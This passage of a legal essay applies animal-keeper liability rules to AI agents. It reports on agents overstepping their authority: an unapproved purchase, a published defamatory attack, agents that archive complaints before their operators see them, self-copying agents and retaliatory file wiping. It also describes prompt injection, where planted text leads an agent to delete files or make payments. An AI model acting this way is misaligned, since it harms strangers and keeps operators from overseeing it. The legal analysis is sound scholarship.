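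Prompt injection may fall outside the English rule. In *Gloster v Greater Manchester Police*, which Mulheron also discusses, a police dog slipped his collar and bit an officer instead of the suspect. One judge thought the force wasn't strictly liable, because German shepherds can always be trained to respond to commands and this dog was acting in character. An agent that obeys a stranger's planted sentence is also acting in character, because such agents follow instructions all the time. A victim's lawyer would reply that mistaking an outsider's text for an order is a separate tendency that appears only when someone plants such text. That seems the better argument, but *Gloster* shows that liability can depend heavily on how a court describes the behavior.

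### The First Byte Rule

In *The First Byte Rule* (2023), Hilyard Nichols proposes that courts apply animal liability rules, particularly those for dogs, to AI. Nichols regards animals and AIs as nonhuman intelligences that support people, and argues that the reasons for the animal rules hold for both. Businesses that use AI could then foresee what they might owe, and courts would have existing precedent to draw on.

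The first benefit applies to a business that already knows about a fault. If its customer service bot has misled one customer and the business leaves it running, the business can expect to pay when the bot misleads another. What a court will treat as knowledge, or as an abnormal tendency, is much harder to predict. A private operator faces the same uncertainty without a legal department.

There are many precedents, but they are not very settled, and courts that applied this law to AI would inherit the disagreements. New York reversed itself after 19 years. The leading English case was decided by a single vote, and one appeal judge has called section 2(2) "grotesque".

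A bigger difficulty is that copies of an agent can share the same fault. Owners learn about their dogs one at a time, which works tolerably well because dogs differ. Suppose an update gives the same fault to 1,000 personal agents, and each operator finds out only when his own agent first harms someone. The first victim of each agent, 1,000 people in all, could not use the strict liability rule. Counting other people's incidents as notice would protect most of them, but as incidents accumulate, the fault looks more normal and so easier to excuse. To apply the dog rule sensibly, a court would have to accept published incidents as notice and refuse to excuse a fault because it is common.

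The proposal works best against operators who know that their own agent has misbehaved and keep running it unchanged. It would do little for people harmed as Heyneman's sponsor was, because nothing suggests that his agent had exceeded its authority before.

### One agent and two abusive messages

Suppose Dana uses an agent to sell secondhand furniture by email and has told it to bargain hard. On Monday it sends a vicious message to a buyer who made a low offer. Dana has never seen it do anything like this.

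Dana isn't strictly liable for Monday's message, because she had no notice. The buyer could try negligence, but would have to show that she was careless and that the law compensates this sort of harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should extend the duty of care to economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. A single insult may not be serious enough. Section 23 covers only physical harm, so from here on we assume that a legislature has extended it to abusive messages.

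On Tuesday the buyer complains and Dana reads the message. She now knows what the agent did, but she may not know that it has a dangerous tendency. One message could be a fluke, but this one followed a low offer, and she knows there will be more low offers. A New York court would probably let a jury decide, as it did with the snarling dog.

Dana then adds a line telling the agent to be polite. This would help her in a negligence case but not under the scienter rule, because a keeper who knows of the danger is liable "regardless of his endeavors" to prevent it, an old formula that the Washington Court of Appeals still uses. The edit is also evidence that she knew. But she already knew from the complaint, so the edit doesn't make her position worse, and it may prevent another message.

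On Friday the supplier replaces the model behind Dana's agent with a new version. In *Turnbull v Warrener*, a horse bolted after being given an unfamiliar bridle. His owner knew that horses can react unpredictably to new equipment and that it is wise to start in an enclosed space. The court accepted this as knowledge for the purposes of the Act, but the rider lost because she had accepted the risk. Dana could have taken a similar precaution by making the updated agent hold its messages for her approval for a few days.

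On Saturday the agent abuses a second buyer. Whether Dana has to pay depends on why:

| Cause of the second message | Strict liability under an extended section 23 | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to bargain hard, which she left in place | Probably | Probably |
| A new fault that most copies of the updated model share | Probably not, since she didn't know about it and it may count as normal | Only if she should have tried out the update first |
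| Nobody can tell | Depends on who has to prove that the old tendency survived | Depends on whether any reasonable precaution would have stopped it |

In England, the result in the second row would change if Dana had read that the new version does this. In the third row, if the law presumed that the old tendency survived, she would have to pay unless she could show that it had not. She would then have a reason to keep a copy of the old instructions and a record of which model wrote each message.

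### Why an operator might avoid the logs

When it overruled *Bard*, the New York Court of Appeals objected that the old rule gave owners "little reason to familiarize themselves" with tendencies that might lead an animal to cause harm. The problem is worse with agents, because an operator has to decide to open a log to see what an agent has done, whereas a dog's owner can hardly avoid seeing the dog.

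Suppose an operator would find a fault in her agent if she read its logs. Unless she acts, the fault is expected to cause $1,000 of harm to strangers. She could spend $100 to narrow the agent's permissions, which would cut the expected harm to $300. If she reads the logs, she becomes strictly liable, so she makes the fix and expects to pay $400 in total, including damages. If the rule requires actual knowledge and there are no negligence claims, she pays nothing as long as she doesn't read the logs. She therefore leaves them unread, and society is $600 worse off.

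Under a "should know" standard, a court could treat her as having read the logs. Not reading them would then cost her $1,000, so she would read them and fix the fault. Negligence can have a similar effect even where strict liability requires actual knowledge, because ignoring the logs may itself be careless. If a finding of carelessness would make her pay the full $1,000, she would do better to read the logs whenever the chance of that finding was above 40%.

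That chance depends on what a court expects of a hobbyist. A court could reasonably expect the hobbyist to spend a few minutes each week checking the messages the agent has sent to strangers, even though nobody reads every command that a busy agent runs.

"Reason to know" gives operators a weaker incentive to investigate than "should know", because it requires that they already have the information. It is doubtful that an operator has information in a file she has never opened, but she probably has it once an alert or a complaint reaches her inbox. Flanders's colleagues never complained, but people harmed by an agent can help protect the next victim by complaining to the operator, if they can find one.

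Even a complaint may not reach a person, because many agents answer their operators' email. An agent could apologize and archive the complaint before the operator sees it. The Animals Act treats a keeper as knowing what an employee knew while in charge of the animal, and under the older common law a nine-year-old girl's knowledge was enough to make her father liable. No such rule covers software, but a court could hold that an operator has notice of whatever arrives in an account she has handed over to her agent. Otherwise the operators who supervise their agents least would be the hardest to put on notice.

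## Who is the keeper when many hands shape an agent

Both animal rules make the keeper liable. Dana, whose furniture-selling agent sent abusive messages to two buyers, looks like its keeper because she set it up and gave it its job. But she didn't train the model that wrote the messages, and her supplier replaced that model without asking her. The person a dog lives with usually knows its temper and can restrain it, whereas the person who knows how an agent is likely to behave may not be the one who can restrain it.

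### Owner or possessor

Section 6(3) of the *Animals Act 1971* makes a person a keeper if he owns the animal or has it in his possession, so an animal can have several keepers at once. Mulheron gives the example of *Flack v Hudson*. Hudson advertised for someone to exercise her horse, and Flack rode it about three times a week until it bolted from a tractor and threw her. She died two days later. The court held that Flack had also been a keeper, because she had possession of the horse, but that her estate could still sue Hudson as the owner.

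Under the older common law, liability depended mainly on possession. Ireland's Law Reform Commission, in a 1977 working paper, cites *Walker v Hall*, in which a trainer was liable for a horse he knew to bite, simply because he controlled it. The Commission doubted that an owner without possession was liable at all. The Restatement (Second) also bases liability on possession. Section 509, which Dog Bite Law reprints, covers the "possessor" of a dangerous domestic animal, and section 507 applies to people "possessing" wild ones, according to *Wild Animals or Abnormally Dangerous Domestic Animals* (2016), a guide to Missouri law. The Restatement (Third) extended liability to owners.

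Possession is hard to apply to software. Someone who runs OpenClaw on her own laptop physically possesses the machine and the files. If she rents a server instead, she has only a password, yet she can do almost everything she could do on the laptop. It makes more sense to ask who controls the agent. A man who installs an agent on his mother's computer and manages its settings from his own home would then be in the trainer's position, and she would be in the owner's. Under the English definition, both could be keepers.

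### A teenager's agent

If a child under 16 owns or possesses an animal, section 6(3) also makes the head of the household a keeper. The child is still a keeper, but the head of the household is more likely to have money.

If this rule applied to agents, a father would be liable for an agent that his 15-year-old daughter runs in her bedroom, even if he had never heard of it. Where liability depends on what the keeper knew, section 2(2) lets a victim rely on the child's knowledge, so if the daughter has seen her agent insult people, the law would treat her father as knowing about it. Once she turned 16, he would be liable only if he owned or possessed the agent himself.

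The Act doesn't define "head of a household", which is a problem when two parents share a home. Scotland's 1987 Act is clearer. Under section 5, an animal's keeper includes anyone with actual care and control of a child under 16 who owns or possesses it. A grandmother looking after the child for the summer might therefore count.

The Restatement (Second) deals with a similar problem through negligence. Section 390 makes a person liable for physical harm that results when he supplies a thing to someone he has reason to know is likely, because of youth or inexperience, to use it dangerously. The same reasoning might apply to a parent who gave a reckless 13-year-old an agent with a payment card, though a lost bank balance isn't physical harm. A parent with no reason to expect trouble would not be liable.

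The English rule is harsher on parents when a child has an agent than when a child has an animal. Almost any parent would notice a goat in the house, but they could easily miss a program on a bedroom computer, which makes no noise and needs no feeding. The rule is easier to defend when the parent pays for the model or the server, because the monthly bill gives them some notice of the agent.

### Five parties to one agent

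A personal agent often depends on five parties: its operator, the model's developer, a software project such as OpenClaw, the developer of an add-on, and a hosting company that rents out the computer it runs on. An add-on is a downloadable package that gives the agent a new ability, such as booking restaurant tables.

Their usual powers look roughly like this:

| Party | Can it stop the agent? | What does it know about the agent's tendencies? | Can it change the agent overnight? |
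|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, if she notices in time | How this agent has behaved, if she reads the logs | Yes, by editing its instructions or access |
| Developer of a rented model | It can cut off the account, but the operator may switch to another model | Test results, and perhaps the requests sent to its own model | Yes, by replacing the model |
| Developer of a downloaded model | No | Test results for the model as released | No |
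| Software project | Not a copy that is already running | Faults that users report | Only copies that install its update |
| Add-on author | Usually not | How the add-on works | Only if the add-on updates itself |
| Hosting company | Yes, by shutting down the server | Little, unless someone complains | Not normally |

No party in the table has both full knowledge and full control. The operator comes closest, and only she decides the agent's job and which accounts it can use. She can also keep the other parties from learning much, as MJ Rathbun's operator did by rotating models.

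A hosting company's power to shut down an agent may not make it a keeper. English courts have been unwilling to treat landowners as keepers just because an animal is kept on their land. DWF's *Bull v Helps and Helps* (2024), a note by the law firm that acted for the defendants, describes a woman who kept two horses in the defendants' paddock. She alleged that they had frightened the horses by driving a small tractor through a corner of it. As she led the horses to the gate, one reared and kicked her in the face. She sued in negligence and under the Animals Act. The court struck out the Animals Act claim because the defendants weren't keepers, and she appealed and lost. According to Deans Court's *David Boyle successfully represents defendants in appeal striking out claim*, a note by their barrister's chambers, the defendants argued that possession requires current material control over the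 animal.

An Irish judge was stricter in *Noonan v Hartnett*, which the Law Reform Commission discusses. A landowner let a man graze cattle on her land, and he agreed to handle the fencing and herding. The cattle broke out and damaged a crop. The judge held her liable, although she didn't possess the cattle, because she had brought them there for her own gain. A hosting company also takes in other people's agents for gain, so the same reasoning could apply to it. But the Commission doubted much of that reasoning, and a host that rents out thousands of servers usually doesn't know which ones run agents.

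In an opinion reprinted by animallaw.info, an American court declined to distinguish owners from possessors. It treated "the exploitation of the high risk dangers" of displaying an animal to the public as the wrong. Everyone who took part in the display or facilitated it could be responsible. This reasoning might apply to a company that invited the public to watch its agents act without control. It fits an ordinary hosting company badly, because danger is not what attracts its customers.

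It is harder to decide whether the developer of a rented model is a keeper. In England, a horse's owner remains a keeper while someone else rides it, so one could argue that a company remains the keeper of a model while customers use it. The obvious reply is that the model is only part of the agent. Without the operator's tools and instructions, the model can only return text, and the developer neither chose the agent's job nor gave it access to anyone's accounts.

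That answer is less convincing when the developer has just changed the model, since Hudson couldn't alter her horse's temper while Flack was riding it. A legislature could make the developer a second keeper for harm that a replacement model causes, leaving the operator as keeper for all other harm. If the legislature also followed *Flack v Hudson*, an operator whose own files the new model deleted could sue the developer without proving negligence. But the parties would spend a lot of money arguing over whether the model or the instructions had caused the harm. Developers may also be liable as makers of a defective product, whether or not they are keepers.

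### The objection that machines have makers

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio think the makers' role is a reason to abandon the animal comparison. In a 2018 paper that Danaher quotes in *Are robots like animals?*, they argue that an animal's owner can only train a creature that exists naturally, whereas a manufacturer creates the robot. Buyers may train the robot afterward, but even a machine that learns depends on people for its initial setup and training. They accept that strict liability and negligence are relevant to robots, but deny that this is because robots resemble animals.

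Danaher replies that the comparison is useful against anyone who thinks nobody should be held responsible for what an autonomous machine does, since owners are already held responsible for autonomous animals. He also doubts that the makers start from nothing, because they inherit techniques and materials from generations of earlier engineers, much as a trainer inherits a species.

The Scottish Law Commission's *Report on Civil Liability in Relation to Animals* (1985) concludes that animals need rules of their own, even though one could similarly object that people cause all such harm, whether they act through cars, chemicals or animals. One reason is that animals are in some sense capable of action and are always somewhat independent of the people who manage them. The same is true of a program that chooses its own next step, whoever built it.

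These replies leave out what happens after the sale. A breeder who sells a puppy no longer controls it, and in England stops being its keeper when the buyer takes over. The developer of a rented model, however, can change the behavior of thousands of agents overnight. Johnson and Verdicchio are therefore right that animals are a poor guide to what developers should owe. Their objection is much weaker against the comparison between an operator and a dog's owner, because both take on something that other people have shaped and decide where it may go.

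### Escaped and abandoned agents

If liability depended only on current control, a keeper would stop being liable as soon as the animal got loose, which is when it is most dangerous. The Law Reform Commission describes an Irish case, *Crean v Nolan*, that had nearly that result. Some beagles strayed after a hunt organized by a festival committee and killed the plaintiff's sheep. The committee wasn't liable because its relationship with the dogs' owners had ended with the hunt. The plaintiff couldn't sue the owners either, since he had no way of knowing whose dogs had killed the sheep.

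Section 6(3) of the *Animals Act 1971* closes part of this gap. A keeper who loses ownership or possession of an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. Without this rule, a keeper could end his liability by releasing the animal. The Scottish Act has the same rule for escaped or abandoned animals. It also provides that the Crown doesn't acquire an abandoned animal, so a keeper can't pass liability to the state by abandoning it.

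Under section 6(4), someone who takes in a stray only to return it or to prevent damage doesn't become its keeper. Otherwise people would have good reason to leave a loose dog alone.

Suppose an operator rents a server in January for an agent that comments on software projects. By April she has lost interest, but her card still pays for the server and a timer still starts the agent. In July it publishes an attack on a stranger. She hasn't looked at the agent for three months, but she can still log in and stop it, so she is its keeper on almost any definition. The English rule matters more if she has lost the password, or if the agent has moved to a server she can't reach. Under that rule, she would remain liable until somebody else took over the agent. If she had sold the account to a buyer who kept running the agent, the buyer would be liable instead.

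The exception for strays would suit a hosting company that freezes an agent's server after a complaint, because the company shouldn't become liable as a keeper by helping. If it ignored the complaint, it still wouldn't be a keeper under the reasoning in *Bull*, though a victim might accuse it of negligence.

A rule that the last keeper remains liable is useful only if someone can find that keeper. Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting* (2025), compare abandoned AI robots with the Burmese pythons in Florida's Everglades. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first snakes. One study they cite traces the population to a few pets released before 1985, and another source reports that raccoons and opossums have since declined by 99%. Nobody knows whom to sue, and no hobbyist could pay for the damage even if identified.

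They expect people to leave robots behind in the same way when they move, die or go out of business. A robot lawnmower might keep mowing after its owner has left, and a driverless taxi might pay for its own electricity out of its fares. In their view, tort law can help when there is a traceable owner with money, a machine worth selling, or an insurance policy. For other cases, they want a licensing system and a fund, paid for in advance, that would reward people for catching abandoned machines and cover the repairs.

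Stone and Stone write about physical robots and admit that the problem hasn't fully emerged. The comparison is weaker for software in one respect, because pythons feed themselves, while most personal agents need a rented model and some need a rented server. An abandoned agent will therefore usually stop when the payment card expires. Until then, the payments may help identify its last keeper. An agent running a downloaded model on an old computer could last longer, since it needs only electricity.

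Software is worse in another respect. As Stone and Stone note, a single released snake would probably never have found a mate, but an agent with the right access can copy itself. The English rule doesn't clearly cover such copies. The man who releases a python remains its keeper, but its young hatch in the wild and have never had a keeper. If a court treated each copy of an agent as a new animal, copies made after the operator walked away might have no keeper either. A statute for agents could avoid this by making the operator liable for every copy until someone else takes it over.

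### When a stranger sets the agent off

Sometimes the keeper has done nothing unusual and another person opens the cage or provokes the animal. In *Baker v Snell* (1908), an employee let his employer's dog loose and urged it on, and the dog, which was known to be savage, bit a fellow employee. Two of the three judges in the English Court of Appeal thought that the owner of such a dog kept it at his own risk, even if another person's wrongful act led to the bite. The judge took the same view in the 1957 circus case, where a small dog had frightened the elephants.

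Lawyers continued to disagree about whether a stranger's interference excuses the keeper. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission's *Report of the Law Reform Commission on Civil Liability for Animals* (1970) lists a stranger's malicious interference among the things that "may be a defence", but cites the circus case to the contrary. In a British parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1970), a speaker said it was "by no means clear" whether an owner was liable when a third party's interference let the animal escape. The Scottish Law Commission later listed such intervention as a complete defense to strict liability at common law.

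In England, the keeper of a dangerous animal appears to be liable under the *Animals Act 1971* even if a stranger interfered with it. The keeper is liable unless the Act provides otherwise, and its exceptions for dangerous animals apply only when the victim was wholly at fault, accepted the risk, or was trespassing.

Under section 510 of the American Restatement (Second) of Torts, the keeper of a wild or abnormally dangerous animal remains strictly liable even if the harm wouldn't have happened without a third person's unexpected conduct, provided that conduct was innocent, negligent or reckless. The section leaves open whether the keeper is liable when the third person meant to cause the harm. In *Isaacs v. Powell* (1972), where a chimpanzee injured a small boy, a Florida appeal court thought the owner might escape liability if someone else's fault, possibly the father's, was the sole effective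 cause of the injury.

An agent can obey text written by a stranger. A tutorial writer may innocently print a command that deletes files, and an agent reading the page may run it. A company may carelessly leave test instructions on a public website. A prankster may post an order to any passing agent without caring what follows. If section 510 applied to agents, the operator would be strictly liable in all three cases. The section leaves unsettled whether the operator would be strictly liable for prompt injection by an attacker who means to cause harm.

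Negligence law offers some guidance on deliberate interference. Mulheron contrasts two English cases about animals on roads. In *Hole v Ross-Skinner*, horses got out after someone, apparently poachers, cut a fence at night. The landowner wasn't negligent, because even a double padlock on the gate wouldn't reliably have kept poachers out. In *Wilson v Donaldson*, walkers left a gate open and cattle reached the road. The farmer was negligent because walkers used the path regularly, he knew where the cattle would go, and a chain would have been cheap.

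As in the first case, an operator can't reliably prevent the intrusion, because hostile text can get past any defense against prompt injection. But unlike the landowner, the operator can limit what happens once that text gets in. An agent that must ask before it sends money can read a planted order without carrying it out. Under section 442B of the Restatement (Second), which Dog Bite Law also reprints, a careless defendant escapes liability for harm that a third person intended only if that harm falls outside the risk the defendant created. An operator who lets an agent read strangers' messages and make payments has created the risk that a thief will exploit the agent.

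It is less clear whether a careful operator should also pay. The attacker is often impossible to find, and the operator chose to run something that may take orders from strangers. But a hijacked agent does what the attacker has chosen, unlike a tiger that a vandal lets out, so the operator would be paying for someone else's plan. *Baker v Snell* weighs against the operator on this point, since the person who set the dog on the victim also had a plan. A court that followed it could make the operator compensate the victim and then seek recovery from the attacker. That seems fair when a single planted sentence misdirects an agent still under its operator's control, because the weakness existed before the attack.

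Holding the operator liable seems less fair when an attacker takes over completely, changes the passwords and runs the agent for weeks. The attacker is then like a dog thief. Under a rule based on possession, only the thief is the keeper. Under the English Act, the thief becomes a keeper but the owner remains one too, so the owner may have to pay for what the dog does in the thief's hands. Copying that rule for agents would make an operator liable for a program she could neither see nor stop. A better rule would end her strict liability once she had lost control to an identifiable new keeper and reported the theft, though she could still be liable for failing to secure the agent.

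## Which harms and which victims the rule covers

The animal rules cover only some harms and protect only some victims, so finding the keeper doesn't settle a claim. Sections 22 and 23 of the Restatement (Third), which Lewis & Clark Law School reprints, make keepers strictly liable for "physical harm", meaning bodily injury or damage to land or tangible things. A tiger that kills a neighbor's sheep does physical harm, but shopkeepers who only lose business because a loose tiger empties their street can't use the rule.

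### A sleeping bear and a frightened elephant

The harm must also result from the animal's characteristic risk, which is the kind of danger that led the law to impose strict liability. Under the older Restatement, a keeper isn't strictly liable when a driver runs into his escaped bear, asleep on a dark road. This is true however badly the driver is hurt, because the law imposes strict liability for bears on the ground that they attack people, and a sleeping bear endangers traffic only as an obstacle.

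A test based on whether the keeper could have foreseen the harm would work less well. A keeper who reasonably believes his bear is tame doesn't expect it to maul anyone, yet mauling is the risk that strict liability is meant to cover. Simons reports that the drafters of the Restatement (Third) preferred a test based on risk partly for this reason.

In *Behrens*, frightened elephants knocked down a booth without meaning to attack anyone, and their keeper was still liable. *Lewis v. Oeming* (1983), an Alberta Court of Queen's Bench case about a tiger, quotes the English judge's reasoning in *Behrens*. If someone wakes to find an escaped tiger on his bed and has a heart attack, it doesn't matter that the tiger was friendly. Nor does it matter whether a loose tiger at a funfair bites a visitor or makes him fall while running away. The judge thought it might be unreasonable to make the owner of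 a biting dog pay for everything the dog did afterward, but also unreasonable to limit liability for a tiger.

The American and English rules are closer than the two examples suggest. An American court would probably have held the circus liable too, because a frightened elephant trampling things is one of the main dangers of keeping elephants. The 1957 rule also had a limit, since according to Casebriefs it didn't cover an elephant that simply slipped. The *Animals Act 1971* removed that limit for dangerous species by covering "any damage" they cause.

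English law still has a similar limit for species that aren't classed as dangerous. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Mirvahedy*, the trial judge decided for the owners of the three frightened horses because he thought the link between the horses' tendency to bolt and the crash wasn't close enough. He relied on an earlier case in which the mere presence of horses caused the damage. The owners lost on appeal, but a claimant must still connect the harm to the animal's relevant characteristic. A horse that walks through an open gate and stands in the road is roughly comparable to the sleeping bear, because the harm comes from its presence rather than from a tendency to bolt.

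For an agent, the characteristic risk would depend on why a legislature imposed strict liability. If the reason was that some agents take actions affecting outsiders without anyone's approval, the rule would cover harm from an agent unlocking a neighbor's front door at night. It wouldn't cover a fire that starts because the computer running the agent overheats, since a computer can overheat without running an agent.

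Suppose an agent sends an elderly man a polite but mistaken warning that his bank account is in danger, and he falls on the stairs while hurrying to the phone. As with the tiger on the bed, there was no intent to harm. A court could still reasonably hold the operator strictly liable, because the fall is a bodily injury and unapproved messages to strangers are part of what makes such an agent risky.

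### Money lost without an injury

Pure economic loss is financial loss that doesn't follow from injury to the claimant's own person or property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The company recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 profit on four more batches that it couldn't process while the power was off, because the power cut hadn't damaged those batches.

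The *Animals Act 1971* works similarly. In Mulheron's example, a farmer who can't sell his crops because an animal has damaged them can also recover the lost income. The Oxford University Press chapter on the Act considers a farmer who loses money because officials restrict cattle movements after an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. He can't recover that loss from the owner of a stray animal if none of his own cattle die.

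The best-known reason for refusing to compensate pure economic loss comes from the American judge Benjamin Cardozo. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on a careless audit prepared for someone else, and Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". English courts are also reluctant to find a duty of care to an indeterminate class of people, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes.

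Two other common reasons are that businesses can often protect themselves through contracts or insurance, and that one person's loss may be another's gain. If an agent crashes a café's ordering system at lunchtime, many customers will eat across the street, so the café's loss is larger than society's.

Courts award damages for pure economic loss in some situations. A contract may provide for them, or the parties may have a special relationship, as when an adviser knows that a particular client will rely on him. Some torts, such as fraud, exist largely to protect people's money.

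### Five things an agent might do

Suppose a court has already decided that an agent is a wild animal. The American rule would apply to five common sorts of harm as follows:

| What the agent does | Does the wild-animal rule cover it? | What else the victim might rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Closes a connected garage door on a neighbor | Yes | Negligence |
| Deletes a stranger's files | Only if the files count as tangible property | Negligence, conversion or trespass to chattels |
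| Makes a purchase that its operator never approved | No | Contract or misrepresentation |
| Floods someone with messages | No, unless it damages equipment | Trespass to chattels or a harassment law |
| Falsely accuses someone of misconduct | No | Defamation |

The deleted files are the hardest case. If the agent also ruins the disk, the owner has lost a tangible thing. If the disk still works, coverage depends on whether data counts as property that someone can damage.

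American courts have disagreed in insurance disputes about whether losing data or software counts as physical damage. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona decided that a company had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped the programming from its computers' memory. In 2003, a federal appeal court decided that a policy for damage to tangible property didn't cover customers' lost data and software. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles what "physical harm" means in tort.

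The rule could also treat altering or deleting files as physical damage to the disk. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), an English criminal case, the court reasoned that a hacker who had altered and deleted files had damaged the disks by rearranging their magnetic particles. Under this approach, liability for agents' actions would depend on how the victim's computer stores files. Ordinary deletion often leaves a file's contents in place until something overwrites them, so a victim might have to show what had happened to the particles.

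It would be more sensible to treat deleted files as damaged property, whatever they were stored on. Cardozo's worry hardly applies, because the files have an identifiable owner and the basic loss is the cost of restoring or re-creating them. The owner could then also recover lost profits, as the owner of the spoiled metal did.

A victim could also sue for conversion, which covers the wrongful taking or destruction of someone's property, or trespass to chattels, which covers lesser interference. New York's highest court allowed a conversion claim for electronic records in 2007, but Britain's House of Lords held that year that conversion protects only tangible things. Even in New York, the victim would have to show that the defendant intended to interfere with the property, which is difficult if the operator had only told the agent to free up some space.

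The unauthorized purchase is a clearer case, because a seller who turns away other customers after Heyneman's agent agrees to buy a sponsorship loses only money. He might argue that the agent's promise bound Heyneman, or sue for misrepresentation. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, published a statement on *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarizes the Taskforce's view that someone who presents a chatbot as speaking for him will generally be liable for its negligent misrepresentations. An agent that emails people in its owner's name seems to fit that description.

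Trespass to chattels would be little help to the people Boyd's agent spammed. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel workers. California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails hadn't damaged its computers or kept them from working properly. The wild-animal rule would fail for a similar reason.

English animal law allows a little more recovery for such nuisances. According to Mulheron, people can recover under the Act for the inconvenience of an animal's smell or noise. A stranger's agent that makes someone's phone buzz all night causes much the same nuisance as a crowing cockerel. Damage under the Act also includes impairment of a person's mental condition, so a statute that copied it could cover someone who became mentally ill after an agent harassed him.

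### When an agent accuses someone

The wild-animal rule doesn't cover the attack on Shambaugh, no matter how dangerous a court considers MJ Rathbun, because the attack threatened his reputation and did not harm his body or belongings. The natural claim is defamation, the tort of publishing a false statement that harms someone's reputation, which has its own rules about fault.

In the United States, those rules come partly from the constitutional protection of free speech. Public officials and public figures must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals must prove negligence or worse, at least when the statement concerns a public matter. The law does not recognize a state of mind in software, so Shambaugh would have to prove that the operator was at fault.

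MJ Rathbun's operator denies having read the attack before the agent published it. Shambaugh might well lose if that is true and a court considers him a public figure in the debate over AI-written code. He would have a better chance as a private individual, because letting an agent write about named people without anyone checking the facts seems careless. He would also have to rely on the invented details, because calling someone prejudiced or insecure is usually an opinion, and American law doesn't treat pure opinion as defamation.

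Fault matters less at the outset of a claim in English law. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025), a claimant must prove that the statement was published, that it referred to him, and that it caused serious harm to his reputation. The blog describes a journalist whom Microsoft's Copilot accused of committing the crimes he had reported on. The accusations against Shambaugh are far less serious, and he thinks the attack on him mostly failed, so he might not be able to prove serious harm.

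It is also unclear whether a hobbyist published the statement at all. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* describes the Taskforce's view that whether a person has published an AI's output depends on whether he reviewed it or used the AI publicly in the course of business. Whittaker says that businesses which use AI to publish content will probably be liable as commercial publishers, and will lose several common defenses if no human reviewed the text.

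A private operator may keep one of those defenses. Under the *Defamation Act 1996*, someone who isn't the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement can escape liability if they took reasonable care and had no reason to think they were contributing to a defamatory publication. Whether a hobbyist was careless may therefore matter even in England. The defense becomes much weaker once complaints arrive, and MJ Rathbun kept running for six days after the attack.

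A conventional publisher is much easier to deal with, as Shambaugh found when the news site Ars Technica covered the attack. Its article contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Shambaugh recounts that the site admitted the mistake and the reporter apologized. He could easily identify who was responsible, and the site had a reputation to protect.

### Victims who provoke or approach an agent

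Under section 25 of the Restatement (Third), a victim who was partly at fault recovers less. If an agent does $10,000 of damage and the victim bears 30% of the responsibility, the operator owes $7,000. The victim might be at fault for ignoring an obvious warning or not backing up important files.

Section 24 makes an exception for people who, like zoo visitors, approach the danger "for the purpose of securing some benefit". Another official example, which Simons quotes, is a vet or groomer who takes in a dangerous dog for money. She can't claim strict liability, but she can still sue for negligence, such as when the dog's owner didn't mention that it bites.

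A security tester who charges a fee to attack someone's agent is in the vet's position. The businessman who negotiated with Heyneman's agent also wanted a benefit. But a vet knows she is handling a dog, whereas someone who receives an email signed with a person's name may not know that software wrote it. The exception should apply only to people who know they are dealing with an agent, which would also give operators a reason to label their agents honestly.

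If Shambaugh had otherwise had a claim, section 24 shouldn't have blocked it, because he had already turned the agent away when it attacked him. Matplotlib benefits from outside contributions, so an operator's lawyer might still argue that its maintainers invite contact with agents.

Some people deliberately bait agents. A reader of Shambaugh's blog commented that MJ Rathbun's pages had attracted many prompt injection attempts after the attack became known. Suppose one of these people plants an instruction to delete files, and the agent deletes that person's own files. In England he would probably recover nothing, because the Act excludes damage that is wholly the victim's own fault. The Oxford University Press chapter cites the case of a man who kicked a police dog before it bit him. In the United States, section 25 would reduce his compensation, possibly to very little. Section 24 might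 also apply if he wanted a funny screenshot, since that is arguably a benefit.

It would be different if the agent deleted a third person's files, because a victim's compensation shouldn't fall when someone else provoked the agent. In the Alberta tiger case, a young worker unlocked the enclosure gate in the dark to retrieve a cap. He said he hadn't known that colleagues had been poking branches through the fence beforehand. Under the principle behind section 25, their teasing wouldn't count against him, but his decision to open the gate would.

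An ordinary critic shouldn't count as a baiter either. Someone who rejects an agent's code or complains about its emails is not at fault if the agent attacks him. If criticism counted as provocation, operators would owe least to the people who try to stop their agents from misbehaving.

England also has a complete defense against people who voluntarily accept a risk. They must have fully appreciated the risk and exposed themselves to it, so clicking past a general warning about AI wouldn't be enough. The Act doesn't treat employees as accepting the risks of their jobs, so a part-time assistant whose boss tells her to work with his agent could still claim strict liability. In the United States, she might not be able to under Section 24, since she works with the agent for pay.

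Trespassers get less protection. Under section 5(3) of the *Animals Act 1971*, a keeper isn't strictly liable to a trespasser on the premises where he keeps the animal, unless he uses it as a guard there and doing so is unreasonable. An English court thought it reasonable to keep a fierce Alsatian to guard a locked scrapyard.

A hacker who breaks into an operator's computer is most like a trespasser. It seems reasonable for a guard agent to lock him out, even if he loses the files he was using for the break-in. An agent that strikes back by wiping the computer the attack came from is much harder to defend. Hackers often work through machines they have hijacked, so that computer may belong to someone who hasn't trespassed and who should have the full protection of the rule.

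### Could a legislature cover non-physical harm?

The wild-animal rule, with its present limits, would not cover most of what personal agents are known to have done to strangers. A legislature that wanted strict liability to make much difference would have to extend it beyond physical harm.

The main objection is Cardozo's. Suppose an agent corrupts a restaurant supplier's order system, and the supplier spends $4,000 on repairs. Two hundred restaurants get no deliveries that day and lose $500 each, or $100,000 in total. Their waiters lose tips, and the farmers who supply the food sell less. One corrupted system can affect everyone who depends on it, while a tiger can attack only the people near it.

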